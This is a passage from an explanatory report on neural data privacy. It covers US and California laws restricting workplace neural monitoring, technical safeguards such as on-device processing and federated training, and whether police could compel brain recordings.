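The United States has no federal law specific to neural data. The MIND Act, which had not advanced by May 2026, would only order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). The commission can already pursue companies that treat customers unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and it doesn't directly regulate medical devices (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*).

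UNESCO's recommendation, which its member states adopted in November 2025, has the widest scope of the measures in the table, but it is also the easiest to ignore because it isn't binding. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) lists eye tracking, heart rate monitoring and the analysis of facial expressions among the sources of "indirect neural data".

### Would technical protections work for brain data?

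A headset could analyse brain signals itself and send out only what the wearer asked for, such as a command in a game. The company would then have no archive like Emotiv's that it could share, hackers could steal or someone could run a better decoder on in ten years. Model compression would help, because people may not own a computer powerful enough to process their own brain data, as Ienca and colleagues point out.

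Processing brain signals on a headset protects the wearer less when somebody else decides what the headset reports. Ienca and colleagues describe government-backed projects in China in which factory workers wore devices that detected changes in their brain activity, so that managers could monitor productivity and adjust the pace of production. Processing the signals inside the device would keep the recordings from the managers but still give them the information they wanted. A cleaner whose arrival times appear in a camera's log is in much the same position.

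Engineers could also filter out the signals that a device doesn't need. One proposed tool, the Brain-Computer Interface Anonymizer, was at an early stage when Ienca and colleagues wrote, and they doubted that the technology of the time could separate the signals that serve a stated purpose from the rest of a recording. The implant researchers have since done so in one narrow case by training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. But an employer or a police force that controls the software can switch such a filter off.

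Federated training would let hospitals or headset owners improve a shared brain decoder without pooling their recordings. This would limit the damage from a single break-in, but attackers might be able to reconstruct recordings from the model updates that participants share. Researchers have mostly tested such attacks on pictures and text, so it is uncertain how well they would work on brain recordings.

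Adding noise to the updates would hurt accuracy because brain studies are small. Gboard's noise comes to only about 0.005 on each weight because it is spread over 6,500 phones. Spread over the 84 people in the largest comparison of picture decoders, the same noise would come to about 0.42 on each weight, 77 times as much. A study that small would have to choose between a poor decoder and a weak privacy guarantee. This trade-off would be easier for headset makers with many thousands of customers.

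Federated training also protects only the people whose recordings trained the decoder, so it would not protect a suspect if police used the finished decoder on them.

A mental password, like the silent keyword in the implant study, stops a device from turning private thoughts into words when its user isn't trying to communicate. But the electrodes keep recording even without the password, so anyone with access to the raw signals could run a decoder that doesn't require one. An employer could also order a worker to unlock the device. A worker who refused, or who thought about animals to confuse it, would produce a poor reading that the employer could hold against them.

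### Employers and courts

Consent rules are weakest at work, where people may agree to monitoring because they fear losing their jobs. From January 2027, California's AB 1883 therefore bars employers, even with a worker's consent, from using surveillance tools that rely on AI to collect neural data or infer a person's emotional state (CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026)). The ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the source of the data, so it also covers software that infers a call-centre worker's emotions from their voice.

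The law is narrower than the bill's first version, which would also have restricted face and gait recognition and stopped employers inferring workers' religion or disability. The law exempts some aviation and defence work under federal rules or contracts. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) points out that this could add up if courts count each employee separately.

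The law also favours some methods over others. Drowsiness isn't obviously an emotion, so a haulage company could probably keep using a camera that watches drivers' eyelids, but a headband that uses AI to detect sleepiness from brain waves would be collecting neural data. The law allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but it is unclear whether this would cover the headband. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work also has a safety exception.

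Other proposals would go further than California. A bill introduced in Illinois in early 2026 would bar employers from asking for neurotechnology data or using it in decisions about staff, and would bar health insurers from using it to set terms, with some exceptions (Cooley (2026)). Its definition leaves out pupil dilation and breathing rate, so employers could still draw conclusions from those.

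Most of these American laws bind companies or employers and do little to restrain the police. In October 2026 Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, presented the General Assembly with a report from the Secretary-General on neurotechnology in justice systems. The report warned that courts could one day use recordings from a gaming or wellness headset as evidence, and called for a ban on coercive uses (Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026)).

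American law is unclear on whether police could compel a suspect to undergo a brain recording. In 1966 the Supreme Court allowed police to have a drunk-driving suspect's blood taken against his will, because the constitutional protection against self-incrimination covers testimony and not physical evidence. A brain recording is a physical measurement, like a blood test, but it might show what a suspect remembers, which is usually the subject of testimony. If judges treated it like blood, the protection against self-incrimination wouldn't cover it.
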